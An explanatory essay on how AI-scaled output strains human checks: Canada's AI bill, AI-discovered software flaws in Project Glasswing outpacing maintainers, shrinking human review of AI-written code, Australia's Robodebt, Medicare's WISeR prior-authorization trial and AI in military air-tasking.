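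The federal government's own proposal, Bill C-34, dates from 10 June 2026. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) describes a duty on chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and crisis protocols for cases of self-harm, suicide or violence, but does not mention a duty to inform the police. A crisis protocol could include such a duty or only require the chatbot to show a helpline number. Prime Minister Mark Carney promised in September that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant this bill or another, according to Karadeglija's *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). HeadTopics' *Federal government introduces digital safety bill banning social media for children* (2026) reports that C-34 was still before a House of Commons committee in late November.

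A duty to report would take some discretion away from company executives, which matters if the allegation about the global affairs team is true. The effect of such a duty would depend heavily on the penalties. If a company can be prosecuted whenever it fails to report a killer but faces no penalty for a mistaken report, its safest policy is to report almost everyone its software flags. At 700 reports a day, the rate of OpenAI's child-safety reports, spending two hours on each would occupy 175 police officers for a full eight-hour day. The RCMP might then have received Van Rootselaar's messages in June 2025 among thousands of others. Unless someone compared them with the RCMP's records of visits to her home, the police would have had no more reason than OpenAI did to pick hers out.

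## Software: more code and more reported flaws than people can review

AI finds security flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, much faster than the volunteers who maintain it can fix them. The volunteers have to sort the reports, as the police would if AI companies had to report nearly every flagged user. Companies that write code with AI have a related problem, because colleagues normally check each change before it goes into the product, and AI produces more code than they can review.

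### From discovery to installation

The encryption library wolfSSL runs on billions of devices. In 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that would have let an attacker forge certificates and run a convincing copy of a bank's website.

A security flaw passes through six steps. A researcher or program discovers it, and someone reproduces it to confirm it is real. The finder reports it privately to the maintainer (the person or team in charge of the code), who writes and releases a patch. A public notice follows, usually with a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. Finally, users install the patch. Their devices remain vulnerable until they do.

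By convention, whoever finds a flaw publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Keeping the details secret until then protects users, because attackers read public notices too. Google's threat researchers think attackers may now be using AI to work out which flaw a patch fixes, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). A patch therefore protects people who install it quickly but can endanger those who wait.

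### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 so that about 50 partners could use its Mythos Preview model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. *Project Glasswing* (2026), its update of 22 May, reports 23,019 possible flaws in those projects, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 91% of the flaws they checked to be real and confirmed 62% as high or critical.

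By that day Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 patches, according to dashboard text quoted in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed serious flaws. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

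A count taken so early understates how many flaws maintainers will eventually patch. If reports went out evenly over 60 days and every maintainer released a patch exactly 60 days after receiving one, the count on day 60 would be almost zero, even though every flaw would eventually be fixed. Anthropic gave this reason and added that its count misses some patches released without a notice, but it also admitted that its reports were burdening an overloaded system. Its two-week average for a patch may also be too low if it covers only finished patches, because that would leave out slow ones still in progress.

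The dashboard, which Anthropic (2026) last updated on 2 November, allows a fairer test:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported after a human check | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without an independent check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Patches as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

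By November, all the reports from May were more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws among the 1,596 reported by 22 May, they would cover only 39% of them. The true share could be somewhat higher if Anthropic has missed many patches or if many of the early reports were duplicates. But some of the patches surely fixed flaws reported later, so most of the May flaws probably still have no known patch, and the early date explains only part of the low count.

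Between the two dates, the total number of reports grew by about 21 a day and the number of known patches by about three. Reports without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. There is also a backlog of findings that have not yet reached maintainers. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by that route. Some of the others are duplicates or bugs that nobody intends to fix, but Anthropic says a lack of capacity is holding back many real ones. It sends some findings directly to maintainers, partly because some maintainers ask for this. That reduces the backlog, but maintainers then have to reproduce the flaws as well as repair them.

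### VulnCheck's objections

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, an American company that tracks which flaws attackers use, has followed Glasswing since its launch. Some of his criticism concerns the ledger, a public list of digital fingerprints that lets outsiders verify later what Anthropic had found. In June, Garrity calculated in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026) that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its backlog at the pace of the first 60 days. In July, he noted in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) that the ledger had never grown beyond its original 1,611 entries, although more than 150 findings had passed Anthropic's deadline for publication.

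The ledger has since grown to 7,349 entries. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) mentions updates in August, October and November. But for three months outsiders could check very little of what the company claimed. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected to this in June (Schneier 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*), writing that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Keeping unpatched flaws secret is normal, but it also protects the finder's claims from scrutiny.

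Garrity (2026) reports severity data from the August update in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers mostly give ratings in published notices, so these flaws may not be typical, but the outside firms also downgraded many of Claude's ratings in May. Maintainers use severity to decide what to repair first, and they can't do that if nine in ten reported flaws are rated serious.

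Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that over 90% of the reviewed findings are real, because the ledger listed 245 withdrawn entries and only 202 fixed ones. But a withdrawn entry isn't necessarily a false alarm, since Anthropic also withdraws entries when the bug was already known or when an edit to the details produces a new fingerprint. Anthropic's rate, now 94.2%, still overstates how many reports are useful to maintainers, because it includes duplicates and real bugs that they will not fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received five findings, of which one was a vulnerability, one an ordinary bug and three false alarms, though five cases are too few to establish a rate. In November Anthropic lowered its total of reported flaws after discovering that many were duplicates of one another, so some maintainers had probably spent time on the same bug twice.

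### What low exploitation shows about delay

Garrity found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws credited to AI, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws in the first half of 2026. He concluded that AI discovery had been overhyped. The figure suggests that attackers are no more drawn to flaws found by AI than to others, and that the feared wave of attacks had not arrived by mid-2026.

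The low exploitation rate is much weaker evidence that slow patching is safe. The public usually hears of a flaw only when a patch exists or the deadline has passed, so the low rate may partly be a result of patching. The thousands of flaws still in private queues are mostly missing from the data. Evidence of attacks also tends to surface late, and Glasswing had been running for less than three months when the period ended. If attackers eventually exploited 1.3% of the reported flaws without a known patch, that would be nearly 60 flaws, and nobody can reliably predict which ones.

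When the number of reported flaws grows and the share that attackers exploit stays stable, the number of exploited flaws grows too. Google's researchers counted 10,740 new flaws in August 2026, up from 5,045 in January. They saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws published this year, but recorded 141 exploited flaws in eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's counts are higher because it uses a different catalogue. One of the 141 was probably a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that an AI agent had discovered. Attackers were using it within four days of its publication.

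Garrity reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (2026), organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to exploit, and 107 days to patch others. The samples differ, so the medians can't be subtracted, but many attacks evidently come before the patch is installed. Slow installation therefore matters even when the maintainer releases a fix quickly.

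Delay before publication is also risky because someone else may find the same flaw. Of the flaws listed in the ledger, Garrity found 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In these cases the other finder was presumably harmless, but an attacker with a similar model could search the same code.

### How the US database and large vendors responded

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database, where its analysts add a severity score and a list of affected products to CVE entries. Security staff use these details to decide what to patch first, so NIST in effect does part of the sorting for thousands of organisations. According to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026), submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST had acknowledged the problem by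 early 2024. AI therefore added to an existing backlog. NIST's Harold Booth told a conference in April 2026, "Our ability to keep up is just not there," as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

That month NIST stopped trying to analyse every entry. Its staff now prioritise flaws that attackers are known to exploit and flaws in critical software, list the rest as "lowest priority", and no longer routinely add details to entries from before March 2026. In August NIST asked the public how to modernise the database for AI-driven research (Poireault 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

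This order of work makes sense because so few flaws are exploited. But a rule based on known attacks can't protect the first victims, and an organisation whose software is not on the priority list has to sort through the flaws itself. Many organisations may not realise this. IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026) quotes a researcher as saying that plenty of businesses still treat the database as one reliable source of truth.

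CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, made a similar change for patching. It dropped fixed deadlines in June and told organisations to start with exploited flaws and machines exposed to the internet, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). It recommends patching within three days in the most dangerous cases.

Large vendors mostly responded by releasing more patches. Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in its July update, compared with 309 a year earlier, and Microsoft fixed a record 622 that month, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). By November Microsoft was fixing more than 1,000 a month. These companies have paid staff who can repair their own code without waiting for someone outside the company to respond. Anthropic says users of its Claude Security tool patched over 2,100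 flaws within three weeks, and attributes the speed to businesses fixing their own code.

Volunteers have fewer options. Stenberg closed curl's bug bounty programme in January because AI-generated reports were overwhelming his team. Ending the rewards reduces the incentive to send good reports as well as bad ones.

Anthropic promises to agree on a sustainable pace with maintainers before sending a project large numbers of reports, but it is also shortening its deadlines. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days before publication for serious flaws and 45 for others, instead of 90. If a maintainer does not reply within 15 days, the company will try to escalate the report to an outside coordinator. Shorter deadlines leave attackers less time to find a flaw independently and may push neglectful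 maintainers to act. But they don't help a volunteer who is already working as fast as she can, and if she misses the deadline, the details may become public before a patch exists.

### Approving code at one company

Programmers also have an approval chain for ordinary changes. A developer writes code and submits it as a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the shared program. A colleague reads it, may ask for corrections, and approves it. Someone then merges it.

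In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times the level of early 2025. The paper attributes a smaller increase, of about 1.46 times, to AI itself, because output was also rising for other reasons. Even that estimate is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI.

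| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests the company submitted before, it now submitted 310, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. Of these, the number that drew a written comment from a human reviewer rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no other person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but the number of approvals without any comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have been running out of time, although a person can read code carefully and approve it without commenting.

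AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same developers. Late in the study, the company began letting software approve some changes automatically, which shortened the wait by removing the human check.

He et al. describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though the share of pull requests that were not merged rose from 9% to 15%. The share of reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But a revert requires someone to notice the error, and fewer people were reading the code. He et al. acknowledge that their measures miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. They also did not test whether the AI reviewers overlook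 the same mistakes that the AI authors make. If they do, 84% coverage provides much less protection than it appears to.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which examined public projects of AI developers and other organisations, found that humans reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests. The rate was typically eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use, but this gap disappears when the analysis weights contributors differently. For people who run fleets of AI agents, the rate was only about 50% before such tools were common and then fell below 30%. In the open-source projects examined in *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people made with AI closed without an explicit review. Outsiders' AI-assisted changes passed with less scrutiny than those of core members, who know the code better.

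### From more code to more releases

A merged pull request still has to be released before it reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, before and after they adopted AI tools. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, saved code changes rose by 180%. Pull requests rose to about 2.5 times their earlier number, a somewhat larger increase than at the company He and colleagues studied. But the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%.

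Demirer and colleagues explain this by human bottlenecks in reviewing and releasing software. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next, which means that more of one can hardly make up for a lack of the other. In a simplified version with one stage, equal weights and a fixed amount of human effort, finished output *Y* depends on the amount of code *X* as follows:

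*1/Y³ = ½(1/X³) + ½*.

In this example, code and human work have equal weights and both start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, but even an unlimited amount of code raises it by no more than 26%. The equal weights are only an illustration, but output has a ceiling with any weights as long as people do part of the work.

The figures do not prove that review is the only obstacle. A release can contain more changes than before, so 30% more releases may deliver more than 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues have little direct information on quality. In the four app marketplaces they examined, the number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not. Either many of the additional apps are poor or people need time to discover them, and the data cannot distinguish between the two. The study by He and colleagues did not count releases,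 so we don't know how much of the doubling at their company reached its customers.

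## Benefit debts and medical claims: Robodebt and Medicare's WISeR trial

The software company that set out to double its pull requests ended up letting programs approve some of them without human review. Australia's welfare agency removed a human check in 2016, with far worse results, when it used software to determine that people owed the government money. The scheme, known as Robodebt, was simple automation and used no AI. It compared two databases, divided annual incomes by the number of fortnights and sent out letters. In the US, companies working for the public health insurer Medicare have used AI to screen requests for treatment since January 2026. In both cases, most errors come to light only if someone affected objects.

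### How averaging produced false debts

Australian benefits depend on recipients' earnings each fortnight, which they report themselves. The tax office has annual totals. Services Australia, as the agency is now called, says it calculated some debts from averaged tax data when the reported earnings and the tax totals differed for no known reason. The annual total was usually right, but averaging assumed that people had earned the same amount each fortnight.

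Suppose a woman is unemployed for the first 13 fortnights of a year and receives a benefit of A$550 each fortnight. She then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight, stops claiming and works for the other 13. Under a simplified version of the rules, a recipient loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight.

| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
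| Income per fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Income per fortnight in the job | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight while unemployed | A$550 | A$100 |
| Overpayment across 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

She reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but the software calculates a debt of A$5,850. People with irregular work were at risk of being charged false debts like this. So were students, because the Australian tax year and the academic year don't coincide, as Austaxpolicy points out. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, said in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that he had warned about the method in 2017 and thought "they can't possibly have done that".

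The agency had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt, but a compliance officer used to examine a mismatch and could ask the employer for pay records before the agency claimed a debt. The 2016 online system skipped this step in most cases. Instead, the agency asked recipients to explain the difference, and if they did not reply or could no longer find payslips from several years earlier, the system averaged their income and raised the debt. In practice, recipients had to disprove debts that the law required the government to prove.

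This removed the bottleneck, and the agency went from about 20,000 reviews a year to as many as 20,000 letters a week, because recipients now had to do the slow work of finding old pay records. Some were unable to respond because of disability, disadvantage or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. File markers meant to protect vulnerable people often lapsed. The system could not distinguish someone who had no answer from someone who had moved house and never got the letter.

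### Five years of warnings

The official inquiry, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. She traced the first clear warning to late 2014, before the pilot began. That was when lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the benefit rules, advised that debts based on averaging would not be consistent with the law. The 2015 cabinet proposal nevertheless stated that no new legislation was needed.

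By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. In January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. This outside audit came with the power to ask for documents and could have ended the scheme. But Commissioner Catherine Holmes found that the departments had tried to mislead and impede the Ombudsman. His report that April criticised the letters and the online system but did not rule on whether averaging was lawful, and officials could then cite it to defend the scheme.

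Recipients who appealed to a tribunal had more success. From 2017, many first-level rulings rejected averaging, but each settled only one person's debt, and rulings at that level were not published. The government could have appealed to the next level, where a decision would have been public and harder to ignore, but it accepted the individual losses and kept averaging for everyone else.

The government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone in November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case in the Federal Court. By then it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or about A$4,000 each, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Federal Court found that people had paid about A$751 million. The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* puts the amount collected at over a billion, which is probably a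 confusion of debts raised with debts paid. In 2020 the government cancelled the debts and settled a class action for A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to a further A$475 million.

The debts averaged about A$33 million a month over the scheme's life. At that rate, stopping the scheme in April 2017, when the Ombudsman reported, would have avoided roughly A$1 billion in debts. The true figure is probably higher, because the agency raised few debts before the online system started.

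Holmes called averaging "patently unreliable" in the preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). A better program would have made little difference, since the formula did exactly what officials wanted. The people who could have stopped the averaging had legal advice against it from the beginning.

### How a request moves through WISeR

Traditional Medicare, which the US government runs itself, mostly pays for treatment without requiring doctors to get permission first. Private Medicare Advantage plans, which many older Americans choose instead, routinely require this permission, known as prior authorization. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) extended prior authorization to 13 more services under traditional Medicare in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction),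 is due to run for six years. It covers treatments such as steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds, and excludes emergencies.

A doctor who wants to give a patient a spinal injection sends the medical notes to the company CMS has hired for that state. The company's software checks them against Medicare's existing coverage rules. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the aim is to approve as many requests as possible automatically, and most answers should arrive within 72 hours. Software may not refuse a request without review by a licensed clinician with relevant expertise.

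After a refusal, the doctor can send more information as often as she likes and ask to discuss the case with a clinician at the company. She or the patient can formally appeal only after she has given the injection and billed Medicare, and Medicare has denied the claim. Before giving the injection, she must warn the patient in writing that Medicare may not pay. She can also skip the approval request, but then the same company reviews the bill before Medicare pays it.

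### Paying reviewers a share of the savings

Medicare reimburses the regional contractors that normally process its claims for their review costs. The WISeR companies instead receive a share of the money Medicare saves. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that is suing CMS for records, puts that share at up to 20%. The companies lose the payment for a case if someone wins an appeal. CMS also audits their decisions, reduces their pay for poor quality and can expel them from the trial. But according to the records EFF obtained, a low quality score reduces a company's payments by only 5–10%.

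As a hypothetical example of how these rules interact, suppose a company gets 20% of the savings and each procedure costs US$2,000. A thousand justified refusals earn it $400,000. If it also refuses 200 requests that it should have approved, and one in ten of these refusals is reversed, the other 180 earn it another $72,000. A 10% penalty for poor quality then reduces its total to $424,800, which is still more than the $400,000 it would have earned without the wrongful refusals. If half of the wrongful refusals were reversed, it would end up with $396,000, slightly less than if it had made none. The penalty therefore deters wrongful refusals only if many people challenge them or CMS is willing to expel companies.

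The example leaves out the companies' own cost of handling repeated requests, which discourages careless refusals. No one has shown that a company refused treatment on purpose to make money. But Aghion and Tirole's worry about subordinates with their own aims applies here even though the software has none, because the company that sets it up has revenue to protect.

### Delays and refusals in the first months

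The best information on the trial's early performance comes from the CMS records released through the lawsuit. They include letters in which the agency confronted four of the six companies between January and March. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, describes their contents:

| Company | State | What CMS complained about |
|---|---|---|
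| Genzeon | New Jersey | 459 cases without a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Zyter | Arizona | No decision letters to doctors or patients |
| Virtix Health | Washington | Blank or incomplete letters and questionable patterns of refusal |
| Innovaccer | Ohio | Online portal still closed after a month's extension |

Most of these failures were in the parts of the process around the AI. Zyter replied that its problems were technical and had not affected the clinical reviews. That may be true, but a quick decision doesn't help a patient if nobody sends it, and EFF reports that one request went unanswered for 83 days. CMS launched the trial six months after announcing it. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned the agency that its software was not fully tested and said it would approve every request automatically until it was. If it did so, its early approvals in Ohio can't be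 used to judge whether the patients needed the treatment.

Hospitals describe long delays too. A report from Senator Maria Cantwell's office, *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, draws on a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State. Procedures that used to take about two weeks to arrange now took four to eight weeks. At the University of Washington's hospitals, answers took 15 to 20 days on average. The report compares this with one to three days before WISeR, but those earlier figures seem to be deadlines rather than measured times, since most of these treatments had not needed advance approval. Cantwell, a Democrat, wants to end the trial, and hospitals lose income when Medicare refuses a procedure, so both have a reason to emphasize delays, but the CMS letters make the delays easy to believe.

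One patient in her report, Michael Edgerly, is a 78-year-old retired mail carrier with severe back pain. The company refused his injection on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first request. By then he had cancelled an anniversary cruise.

Two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, approved 47% of requests, according to *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI*, an article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered. In Texas, 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after human review, compared with 92% in Medicare Advantage nationally. AASM, the American sleep-medicine association, cites these figures second-hand from a Washington Post analysis. The comparison with Medicare Advantage is not quite fair, because CMS picked services where it suspected waste, so one would expect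 more refusals.

The rise from 62% to 84% has two possible explanations. Clinicians may have reviewed the software's doubtful cases before anyone sent a refusal, as the rules intend, and found that most of them qualified for approval. Or the companies may have refused these patients first and approved them later, in which case they reversed more than half of their first refusals. CMS could show which happened by publishing how many refusals went out at each stage.

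### The agency's case and its critics

CMS starts from an estimate that a quarter of US health spending is wasted. Its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) cites a figure of $1.9 billion to $5.8 billion for low-value services in traditional Medicare in 2022. Unnecessary procedures can also injure patients. Prior authorization has worked before. Medicare's spending on five types of outpatient procedure, including eyelid surgery and botulinum injections, fell by almost a third, from $51 million in the last six months of 2019 to $35 million in the same months of 2023. When CMS required approval for routine ambulance rides, an evaluation found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths.

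The ambulance result is reassuring about the most serious harms. But a patient who misses a spinal injection will rarely die or end up in hospital as a result. He will be in pain, and this kind of evaluation would not detect that.

Treatment has fallen under WISeR. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports Neprash and Barnett's comparison of the six states with the rest of the country over the first six months. Spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other services in the trial by 19.5%. Services outside the trial showed no significant change, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, so the new requirement is the likely cause. Neprash said it was not yet possible to tell whether the missing care had been "wasteful or necessary". Some of the fall may also come from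 doctors who stopped requesting approval, and these cases are not counted as refusals.

Critics doubt that a busy clinician's signature does much to guard against automation bias, though experts doing their usual work often resist bad advice. EFF asked for any tests of the software's accuracy and bias, but its list of the documents released so far includes none.

Doctors in Washington also say that the trial shifts work onto their staff, who now spend time on requests and resubmissions (Fu, 2026, *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*). CMS would not count the cost of that time as spending, so its savings will look larger than the savings to the whole health system.

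GAO concluded in May that the notice launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies, and that CMS should have submitted the notice to Congress first. In July, a Senate vote to consider a repeal failed 46–50. A House committee approved a ban on funding, but the temporary spending law that followed left the trial running until at least 11 December. ExecutiveGov's *Brandt* (2026) reports that CMS's deputy administrator, Kimberly Brandt, acknowledged in October that "there are a lot of things about WISeR that are not working".

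### Why few appeals do not mean few errors

When few patients appeal, a low number of successful appeals is weak evidence for a company's claim that it rarely makes mistakes. *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports a Bloomberg analysis of five large private insurers, which refused more than 10% of standard requests in most of their Medicare, Medicaid and Affordable Care Act plans in 2025. Patients won about half of their appeals, and nine out of ten in some plans, but few appealed, and many did not know they could.

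The health research group KFF counted 3.2 million full or partial refusals by Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023. Patients or doctors appealed 11.7% of them, and the insurers reversed 81.7% of the refusals they reconsidered. So about 9.6% of all refusals were reversed and 2.1% were upheld, while nobody appealed the remaining 88.3%. The error rate could therefore be anywhere from about 10%, if every unappealed refusal was right, to about 98%, if every one was wrong. The appeals alone cannot narrow that range much, because people presumably appeal when their case is strong or their doctor has time to help.

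A reversal doesn't always prove that the first decision was wrong, because sometimes the doctor only supplied a missing document. A refusal upheld on appeal may still be a mistake.

Appeals are even weaker evidence in the WISeR trial. A patient can appeal only after having the treatment and risking the bill. Someone with back pain who skips the treatment because he hears that Medicare probably won't pay has no claim to appeal, and the company keeps its share of the savings. Patients who can't afford the procedure themselves are the most likely to be missing from the appeals for this reason.

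CMS could measure errors directly by drawing a random sample of refusals and asking independent doctors to judge the original notes without seeing the decision. If 80 out of 400 sampled refusals were wrong, the true error rate would very likely lie between 16% and 24%. A similar sample of approvals would show how much waste the software lets through, which appeals can't reveal because people only appeal refusals.

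AI may also make appeals more common. Claimable, a company that uses AI to write appeal letters, helped Amy Smith, a Kentucky teacher with bile duct cancer, get her insurer to approve a liver transplant after several refusals. If many patients do this, insurers will have to defend more of their refusals, but the people who decide appeals will face a longer queue. Subsidiaries of the insurer UnitedHealth have filed patents on software that could write requests, decide them, appeal against refusals and review the appeals, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, though this doesn't mean anyone uses the software. If one company ran all four steps on the same model, an appeal could repeat the original mistake.

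## Redesigning the chain instead of adding AI to it

Medicare added an approval step and hired companies to run it with software. In most of the earlier cases, an organisation made one step faster and kept the people around it in the same positions. Military writers have proposed deeper changes: shortening the whole process, reorganising the staff, having people make their decisions before the software starts, or having them monitor actions instead of approving them. Most of these proposals have not been put into practice, so there is much less evidence about them.

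### Shortening the air tasking cycle

The 72-hour cycle for planning air strikes dates from the Vietnam War, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. It has lasted because each target needs a suitable weapon, an aircraft that can deliver it, a crew, and often an escort and a tanker. Moving one aircraft to a new target can force planners to rearrange many other missions. Commanders usually can't swap a few dozen targets a day or two ahead, a limit that repeatedly frustrated General Tommy Franks during the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

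| Stage | Hours before the missions | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 72 to 60 | Not covered, since this is mainly strategic planning |
| Developing and ranking targets | 60 to 36 | Keep one current list for all commands |
| Matching weapons to targets | 48 to 18, together with allocation | Collect the facts, while experienced planners choose |
| Allocating aircraft | 48 to 18, together with matching | Calculate a schedule in minutes for people to revise |
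| Writing the order | 18 to 12 | Fill in call signs, radio frequencies and refuelling times |

Allocation suits software best because it resembles parcel delivery. Companies such as FedEx constantly recalculate routes as urgent parcels arrive, and planners could insert a late target in a similar way. A shared target list would also prevent planners from using outdated copies. Staff now keep the list in spreadsheets and slides, and different commands may hold different versions. If an officer moves a site to the no-strike list and a planner works from an older copy, aircraft may bomb the site.

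The two analysts write that AI would speed up steps that take 60 of the 72 hours. That figure counts the overlap between ranking targets and matching weapons twice, and the steps span 48 hours. If allocation fell from between 12 and 18 hours to three, and writing the order from six hours to one, the cycle would shrink by 14 to 20 hours and still last more than two days. To shorten it much further, commanders would have to spend less time on guidance or on choosing targets and weapons, which involve most of the judgement, or reduce the 12 hours between issuing the order and flying the missions.

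Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think getting data about the military's own forces is harder than building the software, since delivery companies already run similar programs. In their example, a target requires four missiles of a type that only specially qualified crews may fire. The software finds a squadron with two suitable aircraft and two available pilots, but the squadron keeps the pilots' qualifications in its own files, so someone still has to call and ask. Units store much of this information in local spreadsheets and notebooks, and hesitate to share it because others might misunderstand it or find mistakes. The Pentagon called for common data standards 20 years ago. It now shares its units' positions well but has made little progress with data on trucks, ammunition and crews. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered all parts of the department to list their data and make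 it accessible.

The main objection is that a faster cycle can carry a wrong target through more quickly. Better data on pilots and tankers would not have corrected the record of the Minab school. A single store could have brought the analyst's note to the planners, but it would also spread a wrong entry to every command at once. In Britain's filter room in 1940, staff reconciled conflicting reports before anyone else used them, and a shared database needs someone to do the same. The two analysts accept part of this objection, writing that speeding up a process rarely improves operations much unless the organisation also changes who decides, who checks and how people oversee the system.

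### Changing the staff

Most armed forces still divide a headquarters into sections for personnel, intelligence, operations, supply and so on, as Napoleon's armies roughly did. Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025), in *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, a study for the think tank CSIS, argue that this is too slow for a war in which AI agents do much of the planning. They describe three replacements:

- **Networked Staff**: the sections remain, but each has only a few people and its own AI agent. The agents exchange data, and the people check the results.
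- **Relational Staff**: several teams of agents each produce a complete plan within seconds, and the commander compares the competing plans.
- **Adaptive Staff**: a small staff works with a planning agent, and other agents keep adjusting the plan as conditions change.

The team gave three language models (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) more than 200 texts on military doctrine, the history of staffs and the ideas of three social theorists. The models helped to develop the three designs and then assessed how each would cope with a Chinese blockade, a campaign of missile and other precision strikes, and a landing. In three workshops, groups of about ten experienced officers discussed the results. The models also produced 90 scores for each design, apparently on a five-point scale:

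| Average score | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Precision strikes | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Landing | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |
| Overall, as published | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.39 |

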